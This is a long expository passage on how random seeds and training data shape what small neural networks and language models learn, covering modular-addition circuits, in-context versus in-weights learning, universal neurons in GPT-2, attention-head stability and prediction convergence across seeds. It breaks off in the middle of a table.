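Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group they examined, as expected for a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each design, recorded which input activated each neuron most, and measured the distance between the designs' distributions. The distance was only 0.02–0.03 between transformers with learned attention and those with constant attention. It was 0.17–0.21 between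 either kind of transformer and the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

They also applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures to all these networks, which produced the best evidence against the original classification. The most Clock-like values came from the networks with side-by-side embeddings, which have no attention and so cannot multiply in the way the Clock requires. The measures seem to detect whether φ and ψ differ rather than whether the network multiplies.

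The two kinds of transformer still clearly differ as populations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that they are very close on all the measures, but their own table lists a distance of 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, labelled a very strong difference. Individual networks of the two kinds overlap on this measure, so it cannot reliably classify a single network. Networks with learned attention were spread widely between the two extremes, so the seed also affected how Clock-like a network looked.

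The networks with learned attention also do some multiplication. A few of their neurons combined the usual waves with a wave in a + b, which attention can produce only by multiplying. A component with under 1% of the variance could still matter for the output. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test makes this less likely, because the networks usually stayed accurate when first-layer neurons were reduced to sums of waves in a and b. But the two studies share their lead authors, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence.

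Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then count the disc and the torus as one class, because flattening a torus in the right way gives a disc. But flattening loses information. At frequency 1 modulo 12, the pairs (10, 4) and (11, 5) are distinct points on the torus and have different sums, yet both end up at the center of the disc. The Pizza needs extra frequencies to distinguish such pairs, so treating the two shapes as equivalent leaves out a real difference in how the networks work.

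### What varies between seeds

With a prime modulus, the seed affects which frequencies a network learns because the task does not favor any frequency over another. Doubling every number in a correct sum, such as 8 + 6 = 14, gives another correct sum, 16 + 12 = 28. Relabeling all the numbers in a perfect network this way therefore gives another perfect network, with the same weights in a different order and every frequency doubled. A relabeling of this kind can turn any single frequency into any other. The argument fails for some frequencies when the modulus is not prime, which fits the preferences McCracken and colleagues found with modulus 66.

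Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer a theory of why networks learn circles. Spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible would take 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. They calculate that the extra separation lowers the loss by only a bounded amount, while the weight decay penalty for it grows with the number of answers. Their theory allows any frequency and describes a single circle, whereas trained networks usually combine several.

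Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the choice of training examples. Most used three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the 29 possible ones. If two networks each used four frequencies chosen at random, the chance that they shared none would be about 53%.

The networks also differed in finer details. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights, as Yip and colleagues' explanation requires. In 78 of those 100, the positions of the peaks closely followed the predicted relation at every frequency, and in 54 the peaks were roughly evenly spaced. Even so, the sum of the neurons' outputs usually approximated the exact area well, with errors below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks.

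Whether two of these networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on which of the four levels of sameness a researcher means. Suppose both follow the Clock perfectly but share no frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the centered kernel alignment between their embeddings is exactly 0. A researcher who compared only their representations would conclude that the networks had nothing in common, even though both carry out the same steps and each stores enough information to identify every number.

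The more abstract descriptions hold for more networks but predict less about each one. A researcher who knows the pattern that McCracken and colleagues found could expect a new network with modulus 59 to contain a handful of single-frequency waves. The researcher would have to examine that network to know which waves they are, or which pairs of numbers it adds with the smallest lead.

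## Learning from context or from stored weights: what the seed and the data decide

A language model can often get an answer from either its prompt or its weights. If a user asks for a company's phone number that appears earlier in the prompt, the model can copy it from there, or recall it if the training data contained it often enough. Answering from examples in the input, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning, and answering from associations stored in the weights during training is called in-weights learning. When both give the same answer, an accuracy score does not show which one a network uses.

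Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed an experiment that distinguishes learning from context from learning stored in the weights, and several later studies reuse it. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character has a numeric label that stays the same throughout training. A small transformer receives eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth, the query, whose label it must predict.

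In some training sequences, the query's character appears three times among the eight labeled drawings. Chan, Santoro and colleagues call these sequences bursty, because words in real text tend to occur in clusters. For these, the network can answer by copying the label next to the matching character or by recalling the label from earlier training. In the other sequences the characters are random, so the query's character is rarely in the context and the network has to recall the label.

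Two kinds of test sequence then show what a network has learned. The first contains four drawings each of two characters that were never in the training data, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters. Stored labels don't help here, so only a network that uses the context can beat 50%. In the second, the query keeps its training label but its character is missing from the context, so only a network that has stored the label can answer.

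### The induction circuit

To explain copying from context, researchers usually propose a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the input is a drawing of X, the label 24, a drawing of Y, the label 25, and then another drawing of X.

1. At each label, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies information about the drawing there into the residual stream. The position of the label 24 now also carries the information "comes after X".
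2. At the query, a head in the second layer looks for a position marked as coming after something that resembles the query. It finds the label 24.
3. The same head copies that label to the output.

The second head, called an induction head, searches for information that the first head has written, so the circuit needs two layers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on bursty sequences. It never learned to copy in this way, but it solved the task another way.

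### How the training data decide

Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time. Increasing the share of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters had the same effect. Results on the first test improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. With more characters, each one appears less often, so the network has fewer chances to memorize its label.

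To the researchers' surprise, networks relied more on the context when the examples of a character were drawings by 20 different people, even though this also made it harder to match a query to a context drawing. They relied more on stored labels when every example was the same image. The variation apparently hampers memorizing more than matching. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly summarizes later work as showing that without rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes, in-context learning takes much more training or never appears.

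In these experiments, no network did well on both tests until some characters became much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the character with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, so a larger α makes the distribution more uneven. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally rare, and the networks learned only from context. With α = 1, the most common character makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%, while the character ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000 draws. Networks trained on this distribution stored the labels of the ten most common characters and still copied from context for new ones. At higher values of α, networks lost in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow α = 1, although Chan, Santoro and colleagues caution that the best value for combining both kinds of learning may depend on the training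 setup.

The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, did not beat chance on the in-context test in any setting tried.

### When recall overtakes copying

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory of these effects. Their model contains two predictors and a switch:

f(x) = α(x)·g(x) + (1 − α(x))·h(x)

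Here g uses only the query and stored labels, and h uses only the labels in the context. α(x), a number between 0 and 1 unrelated to the Zipf exponent, sets how much the model relies on g for input x. In the simplest version, the model always uses whichever predictor has the lower expected error on that input.

The two predictors have different weaknesses. The context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to drawings that resemble the query, but it always gives some weight to the wrong labels. Under one limit the theory considers, a matching drawing can get at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of any non-matching drawing. In a bursty sequence with three matching labels out of eight, the correct label gets at most 3 × 7.4 / (3 × 7.4 + 5), or about 82% of the weight, however long training lasts.

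The stored-label predictor starts out worse but keeps improving. If the same label has followed an item all N times so far, one standard rule gives that label probability (N + ½)/(N + C/2), where C is the number of possible labels. With ten possible labels, this is 55% after five examples, 82% after 20 and 96% after 100. Copying is better until an item has appeared about 20 times, when recall overtakes it. With 1,600 possible labels, recall would need about 3,500 examples to catch up. Real networks don't follow this rule or have this exact limit on attention, so only the direction of the effect applies to them.

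The theory explains much of what the experiments found. Recall from the weights soon works better for common items, while learning from context still works better for rare ones, so an uneven distribution can produce both strategies in one network. The theory also predicts that in-context learning may fade, because examples of even rare items eventually accumulate. Chan, Chen and colleagues report that transformers trained on artificial data and on Omniglot behaved as predicted, and that fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data reduced its in-context learning.

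However, the theory assumes that both predictors are available and addresses only which one the network should use. It does not explain how a transformer develops an induction circuit, or what happens when both strategies could eventually solve the task equally well. In that case, Chan, Chen and colleagues found examples where in-context learning persisted and others where the two strategies coexisted.

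### Why in-context learning appears suddenly

In-context learning often appears abruptly, after a long plateau in the loss. Gautam Reddy studied this abrupt learning in a similar classification task in 2023. According to Chan, Chen and colleagues, Reddy also found that many classes and large variation within them favor in-context learning.

One explanation for the plateau is that a circuit has several parts, each useful only if the others work. Suppose the strength of a circuit is the product a·b·c of three numbers, and training minimizes (1 − abc)². The gradient with respect to a then has size 2(1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.02. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 1.8, about 90 times as large. Training is therefore slow until all the parts have grown, then speeds up sharply.

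The data affect the length of the plateau. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) trained transformers to recall which item was paired with another earlier in the input. The time before they began to improve grew roughly in proportion to N^0.79 × P^2.25, where N is the number of possible tokens and P is the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs made that time almost five times as long.

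### In-context learning can fade

Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps and saw in-context learning decline in some settings, mainly where many sequences weren't bursty and could not be solved by copying from context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying from context was always enough. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

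Deeper networks did not prevent the decline. More characters or a Zipf exponent of 1 slowed it. More drawings per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper. The decline also occurred when the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings from Llama language models, so it is not limited to images. But Singh, Chan and colleagues tested only small networks on a labeling task, not large language models.

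They suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more room there, kept in-context learning for longer. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped recall but not copying. This makes it less likely that wide networks are just better at copying.

A penalty on large weights stopped the fade, at least during the training runs, but the networks then stored few or no labels. The penalty worked when applied to the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, but not to attention alone. Earlier research had located stored associations in the feed-forward layers, so this result also fits the idea that stored labels displace copying.

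Oddly, accuracy on the test for stored labels rose only very slowly as in-context learning faded, even though the networks answered every training sequence correctly.

### The strategy that takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues explained this oddity in a smaller transformer with two layers, eight heads in each and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence had two labeled drawings of characters and a query, which always showed one of those two characters. The networks that had stopped copying from context used stored associations to choose between the labels in the context, rather than simply recalling a label. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

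The table shows the tests that distinguish the three possibilities when training always pairs X with 24, Y with 25 and Z with 31. "Guess" means the strategy does no better than chance.

| Sequence | Context | Query | Copying from context | Choosing among context labels | Pure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | X 24, Y 25 | X | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | guess | guess |
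| Character and label missing | Y 25, Z 31 | X | guess | guess | 24 |
| Only character missing | Y 24, Z 31 | X | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Labels swapped | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 | 24 |

By the end of training, the network picked the correct one of the two labels 98.7% of the time when only the character was missing. When the label was missing too, its accuracy was a negligible 0.08% even after a run 16 times as long, though this was above the chance level of 0.008%. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both main strategies were present, and the answers to swapped labels moved gradually from 25 to 24.

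The two strategies use mostly the same mechanism. In both, heads in the second layer attend from the query to the correct label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, heads at each label initially attend to the previous drawing, as in the induction circuit, but later attend to the label itself. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues believe that these heads then convert each label into something like a typical picture of its character, which the second layer compares with the query, but they could not verify this directly.

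They tested what each layer contributed by combining weights from different points in the same training run. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behavior, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at some point and let the other weights follow their normal course, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. The first layer therefore determined which strategy the network used, and the second layer worked with both.

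Because of this sharing, one strategy can help the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reassigned the labels in every training sequence, so that a network could solve the task only by copying. Its learning stalled for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to choosing among context labels, it learned to copy quickly. Similarly, in the three-number example, a grows faster once b and c are in place.

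That second layer came from a network that had copied from context earlier in training, so it might have kept something from that stage. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a network trained only on data that copying could not solve. Its second layer also worked, but only when they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Later versions had probably become too specialized. Once a network had fully learned to choose among context labels, further training on ordinary bursty data never produced copying.

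The paper's title calls this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition". In the cooperation the paper demonstrates, it is mainly the final strategy that helps copying develop, since the final strategy can develop without copying. The final strategy appeared in the one-layer network, which cannot form the induction circuit, and also when the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position.

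Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues capture the interaction in a toy model, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors to minimize

loss = (E_copy + μ) · E_choose + α·‖a ⊗ d‖²

The vectors a and d represent the first-layer parts of the two strategies, and b and c represent the second-layer parts that they share. E_copy is the error in learning a, b and c together, and E_choose is the error in learning d, b and c together. The last term penalizes having both a and d, and α, now a fixed number, sets the strength of this competition. Because d has 160 entries and a has only 20, d takes longer to learn.

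At first, the model learns a, b and c, and copying appears. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss that only d can remove. Once the model has learned d, copying no longer lowers the loss, and the competition term drives a back to zero. If μ is zero, perfect copying removes the first term, so learning d would not lower the loss and copying persists.

The researchers chose the settings to reproduce the fade, so the match is weak evidence. But the model also predicts that copying should have no lasting disadvantage if the query and the matching context drawing are the same image. In the ordinary task, the two usually come from different people, which makes copying slightly unreliable. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained networks on data with identical images, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network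 like those in the 2023 study, but this result is less conclusive because copying fades slowly in the larger network and had not fully disappeared in the comparison run.

This result also helps explain the case that Chan, Chen and colleagues left open. Two strategies that both reach 100% accuracy can still differ slightly in loss, and over enough training steps that difference can determine which one remains.

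### Choosing the strategy on purpose

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied a more demanding kind of in-context learning, in which a model has to handle a word it has stored nothing about. People who read "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. To test whether language models can do the same, the researchers replaced the embeddings of both words with random numbers and trained a probe to predict the part of speech from the model's activations.

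They used saved checkpoints of BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Early in pretraining, the probe could classify the random words, but by the end it did no better than chance. The models had come to rely on what their embeddings stored about each word. The results are averages over three seeds, so they do not show whether the ability faded at different times in different runs.

To preserve the ability, Anand and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task and reset all the word embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. Because the resets kept erasing stored information, the networks learned to use the context, and they handled new words almost perfectly. But they also stopped relying on stored information about common words, which is often useful. The researchers then reset the embeddings only during the first part of training. With suitable settings,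 these networks recalled common words and used the context for rare or new ones. A longer resetting phase made the networks rely more on context. The penalty on large weights from the 2023 study did not preserve this kind of in-context learning.

A gentler version worked on a pretrained model, GPT-2 large. At each fine-tuning step, Anand and colleagues gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, and afterward they restored the originals. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at completing syllogisms that contained an unknown word. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept and have not tested the method in large-scale pretraining.

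The choice of examples can have a similar effect during fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models with labeled examples in the input and tracked their strategies over time. When the examples were random, and so mostly unrelated to the question, in-context learning declined steadily. When they were all similar to the question, the models relied least on their weights but were more likely to copy labels indiscriminately. A developer can therefore change a model's strategy unintentionally by changing how the training pipeline picks examples.

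### What the seed changes

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a few different seeds, using separate ones for the starting weights and the data. The data seed, which controlled how the sequences were generated and ordered, made little or no difference. The seed for the starting weights affected exactly when in-context learning faded, but the curves kept the same general shape, and every run went through the same strategies in the same order.

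The 2023 study used two seeds per experiment and found no qualitative differences either. Samples this small can easily miss a minority outcome. The 100 BERT models split into groups of 88 and 12, so a researcher who picked two of them at random would have a 77% chance of seeing only the larger group.

The shift in timing suggests that two runs stopped at the same step may be using different strategies, though Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did not make that comparison. In an invented example, one run switches from copying to choosing among context labels at 8 million sequences and another at 12 million. If a researcher stops both at 10 million, the runs will agree on ordinary sequences but tend to give opposite answers when the labels are swapped. Their second layers may look alike, because the heads there attend to the correct label in both runs. The difference would be in the first layer,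 and it would disappear if both runs continued for long enough.

Minor design choices had larger effects than the seed. The researchers tried three common ways of encoding position, and the small transformer learned to copy with only one of them. When they added feed-forward layers and used five drawings per character instead of 20, in-context learning faded and then came back.

In the toy model, the seed sometimes determined whether a strategy appeared in the time available. Most of the 12 simulations followed the usual pattern, but some never left the initial plateau. Something similar happens in real networks on other tasks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen language model with half a billion parameters. They then continued training it 80 times, with different seeds,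 on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the runs scored close to 0% because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored about 25% or higher. With a model three times as large, all the runs did so at 10%. A larger share of questions or a larger model made the outcome depend less on the seed, at least among runs that shared most of their pretrained weights.

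Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the question-forming task that Qin and colleagues had used, with 80 seeds per setting, and here the final strategy depended on the seed. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks always followed the main-clause rule, but some always followed the first-auxiliary rule. Some runs learned the first-auxiliary rule even when all the statements meant to steer the choice favored the main-clause rule.

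## Attention heads and neurons in language models retrained from new seeds

The question-forming experiments distinguished between two known rules, so a few test sentences showed which one a run had learned. A general language model performs many tasks, so researchers who test one at a time will miss most of the differences between two runs. They can instead compare the parts directly, taking every neuron or attention head in one run, whatever it does, and looking for its closest counterpart in another.

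### Neurons with a counterpart in other runs

Researchers at Stanford trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, from five different seeds at each of two sizes. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran these models on 100 million tokens of text. At each size, they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

A neuron can correlate with something in another run even if it has no individual counterpart there, because the layers contain similar information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, and subtracted the best of these matches:

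excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

They averaged this over the four other runs and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. In one run of the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But size alone can't explain these figures, because Pythia-160M is close in size to the smaller GPT-2 and has about the same share of universal neurons as the larger one.

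They also acknowledge that no principle dictates the threshold, and 0.5 is strict. A neuron whose best match is 0.80 and whose best random mixture is 0.35 fails, although it has a fairly close counterpart. Neurons that fail may therefore still resemble neurons in other runs. But because so few pass, someone who describes a randomly chosen neuron in one run should not expect to find the same neuron in the next.

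Nandan, Chou and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), using 5 million tokens and the five smaller GPT-2 runs at three points in training. The table gives the share of universal neurons at three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
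| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles the share of neurons that match, but even at 0.4 nearly nine in ten don't. Between 25% and 75% of the way through training, the share at the middle threshold rises by only about one percentage point, so more training of the same kind probably wouldn't make most neurons match. Both teams studied the same Stanford runs, so the result isn't an independent replication. Nandan and colleagues also compared the runs in pairs instead of averaging over four, which may be why their final share is above 4.16%.

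### What the matched neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each responds to one specific property. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families. The most common kind, found mostly in the first two layers, responds to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada.

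Many of these universal neurons are near duplicates, so they respond to fewer distinct properties than there are neurons. In one model, 105 of them responded to the marker at the start of a text.

In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of some recognizable set of tokens. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, and near the end the balance shifts suddenly toward neurons that lower them. Although few individual neurons recur across runs, Gurnee and colleagues found this progression in all five runs of the larger GPT-2, and much the same one in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

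The evidence about what particular neurons cause is narrower. In one run, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer that hardly affects which tokens the model ranks highest but makes it less confident in its prediction. They confirmed this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values, but did not repeat the intervention on its counterparts in the other seeds. They also found a similar neuron in one run of the smaller model.

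Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero and found that the model's predictions changed substantially. Most of the effect came from the first layer. They write that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little, which is hard to believe because those make up about 94% of the model's neurons. They probably removed a smaller sample as a control, and without knowing how they chose it, we can't tell how much more important the universal neurons are. A fair control group would also need weights of similar size, since universal neurons tend to have large weights.

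### Measuring the stability of attention heads

Bali and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of attention heads across seeds. They trained models with two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and with one of two training algorithms. They trained each of these 24 configurations from 50 seeds. They also trained two configurations of a 12-layer GPT-2 from five seeds each, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,210 runs. The models had between 7 million and 124 million parameters.

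For any prompt, a head produces a table that gives the share of attention from each position to every position it can attend to. Bali and colleagues computed the stability of a head from these tables in four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to two runs, write out each head's table as one long list of numbers, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
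3. Compare the head with every head in the same layer of the other run, and keep only the highest average.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

For a head h in one of N runs, this gives

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_runs max_j [ average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_j) ]

where A_h is the head's attention table and j runs over the heads in the same layer of the other run. Reordering the heads does not change the score.

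In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the end. The drop was larger in models with more layers. In all the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was near the middle. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches came from a similar depth, so the low scores in the middle layers were not simply due to similar heads forming in other layers.

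Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues also report correlations for the two-layer models, but a correlation across only two layers has to be 1 or −1.

This link led them to try weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Their standard training algorithm was Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, without weight decay. Switching to AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but helped little in shallow models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability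 to the tokens that actually come next, hardly changed. Training methods that give similar perplexity can therefore differ in how repeatable their attention patterns are.

The 12-layer comparison is harder to interpret than the others because the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate. The eight-layer runs used the same learning rate for both algorithms, so they are better evidence that weight decay was responsible. Weight decay also does not guarantee matching parts. The Stanford team used it for the GPT-2 runs, and most neurons in those models still had no close match.

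### What the stability score leaves out

Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Bali and colleagues did not subtract a chance level from the best-match score. This matters most for comparisons between layers. In the same models, heads within an early or late layer had similar attention patterns, while heads in the middle layers were more distinct. If all the heads in a layer look alike, every head will have a good match in another run, even if no head has a specific counterpart. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect how varied the heads there are within one model. Subtracting each head's average similarity to all the candidate heads from its best-match score would help to show how much.

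The score also depends on prompt length. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions among tokens. But short prompts make any two heads look more alike. If one head always attends to the previous token and another to the current one, they agree only at the first position, where just one token is available. Their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 1/n, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

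Heads with similar attention patterns can also have different functions. Two heads that always attend to the previous token would score 1.0, even if one copied the token's meaning and the other only whether it has a capital letter. A less obvious problem is that heads in many language models put most of their attention on the start of the text when their function doesn't apply to the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that in one GPT-2 run, the median head's output from that position was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other positions.

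Two heads might each put 90% of their attention there, with one putting the remaining 10% on the previous token and the other on the current token. On a long prompt, their attention patterns would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Yet with outputs like those in the GPT-2 run, the remaining 10% would contribute about twice as much to each head's output as the 90%. The heads would therefore score as nearly identical even though they mostly copied from different tokens.

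Some of the similarity may also come from the text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared 67 open models from 38 families, with up to 117 billion parameters. It reports that attention summarized by token depends on the text and hardly on the model, while attention summarized by head is stable across documents but differs between models. If trained models all tend to attend to the same tokens, even heads with different functions will have partly similar attention patterns.

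### Importance and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues also tested whether the unstable heads matter. They disabled one head at a time by setting its output to zero, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated that increase with head stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative with depth, so they concluded that unstable heads are more important, relative to other heads in the same layer, in later layers.

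They describe the individual correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so the argument depends on the trend across layers. If the trend is real, it is a problem for anyone who analyzes a single model, because the heads that matter most in the later layers would be the hardest to find again in another run.

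The residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, looked much more stable than the heads. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the heads with cosine similarity, and a CKA score of 0.9 is not comparable to a cosine similarity of 0.7. CKA also ignores rotations, so two residual streams can score 1 while storing the same property in different directions.

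Bali and colleagues also used only 100 prompts, and small samples inflate CKA. With that many prompts, linear CKA would be about 0.84 even for two unrelated 512-dimensional layers. They used a nonlinear version, but the comparison still needs a baseline such as untrained networks. Changing the training algorithm barely changed the residual stream's score. Either weight decay affects heads without affecting their combined output, or the score was already too close to its maximum to show a change.

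### Regularities in training

Results were more consistent in PolyPythias, the set of 50 pretraining runs described earlier. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, and each seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are grouped into batches. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to recover seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes did about equally well across seeds. In every model size, this information began to appear after about 1,000 pretraining steps and had mostly reached its final level by 10,000.

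Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds, but their results support only the weaker claim that the same information is about equally easy to extract from each run. Two runs could store parts of speech in unrelated directions and still have the same probe scores. They measured the angle between the directions that probes use, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

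Only the two runs with spikes in training loss, both at the largest size, had final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Statistics of these runs' weights, such as their overall size and variance, diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues could not use these statistics as an early warning, because they could predict final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

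*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) searched Pythia models for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads formed at consistent times during training across seeds, but their positions varied considerably. A head's position within a layer is arbitrary, but its layer matters because it determines which later components can use the head's output.

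### Predictions that diverge and converge again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size to follow how similar the runs' predictions were. If p and q are the probabilities that two runs give to each possible next token, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

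KL(p, q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' next-word predictions is zero if the predictions match exactly. If one run gives two words probabilities of 70% and 30% and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.08. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases during training.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models predict |
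|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly constant | all tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | tokens by their overall frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | tokens that depend on the context |
| after 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | tokens that depend on more of the context |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. They probably diverged because all the runs can learn the same word frequencies, but there are many ways to start using context.

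In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest models hardly converged and ended up agreeing about as much as they had at the start, when they agreed only because none of them had learned anything. The results for the largest size may understate convergence, since the five seeds apparently include one of the two outlier runs.

Agreement was highest for common words and function words such as "the". On rare words, the models differed more at the end of training than at initialization. An average over all tokens can therefore hide large differences on rare words, which often carry much of a text's meaning.

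Fehlauer and colleagues note that convergence resumed when induction heads formed, and suggest that these heads may stabilize training. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which rose during the early steps and peaked at around step 2,000, according to van der Wal and colleagues, then declined until the end. Smaller updates could reduce the differences between runs even without induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the early rise in the learning rate may have affected their results. Separating the two explanations would require varying the learning-rate schedule or delaying the formation of induction heads.

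### The same layout with different heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the overall organization of four runs of a very small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each, and no feed-forward layers. They described each token in a text by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head.

A head's susceptibility for a token is computed by making many small random changes to the head's weights. If the changes that increase the model's overall loss tend to make the token less likely, the head supports that prediction and its susceptibility is negative. If they tend to make the token more likely, the head works against that prediction and its susceptibility is positive.

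Wang and colleagues then used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. In all four runs, the tokens formed a long, thin shape with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Word beginnings were toward one end and brackets toward the other. Tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence lay along one side, opposite word endings. The shapes also developed in similar ways during training.

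The heads behind this layout differed between runs. The table lists the heads that earlier work identified in each run, where 0:1 is head 1 in the first layer and 1:6 is head 6 in the second.

| Run | Attend to previous token | Attend to current token | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
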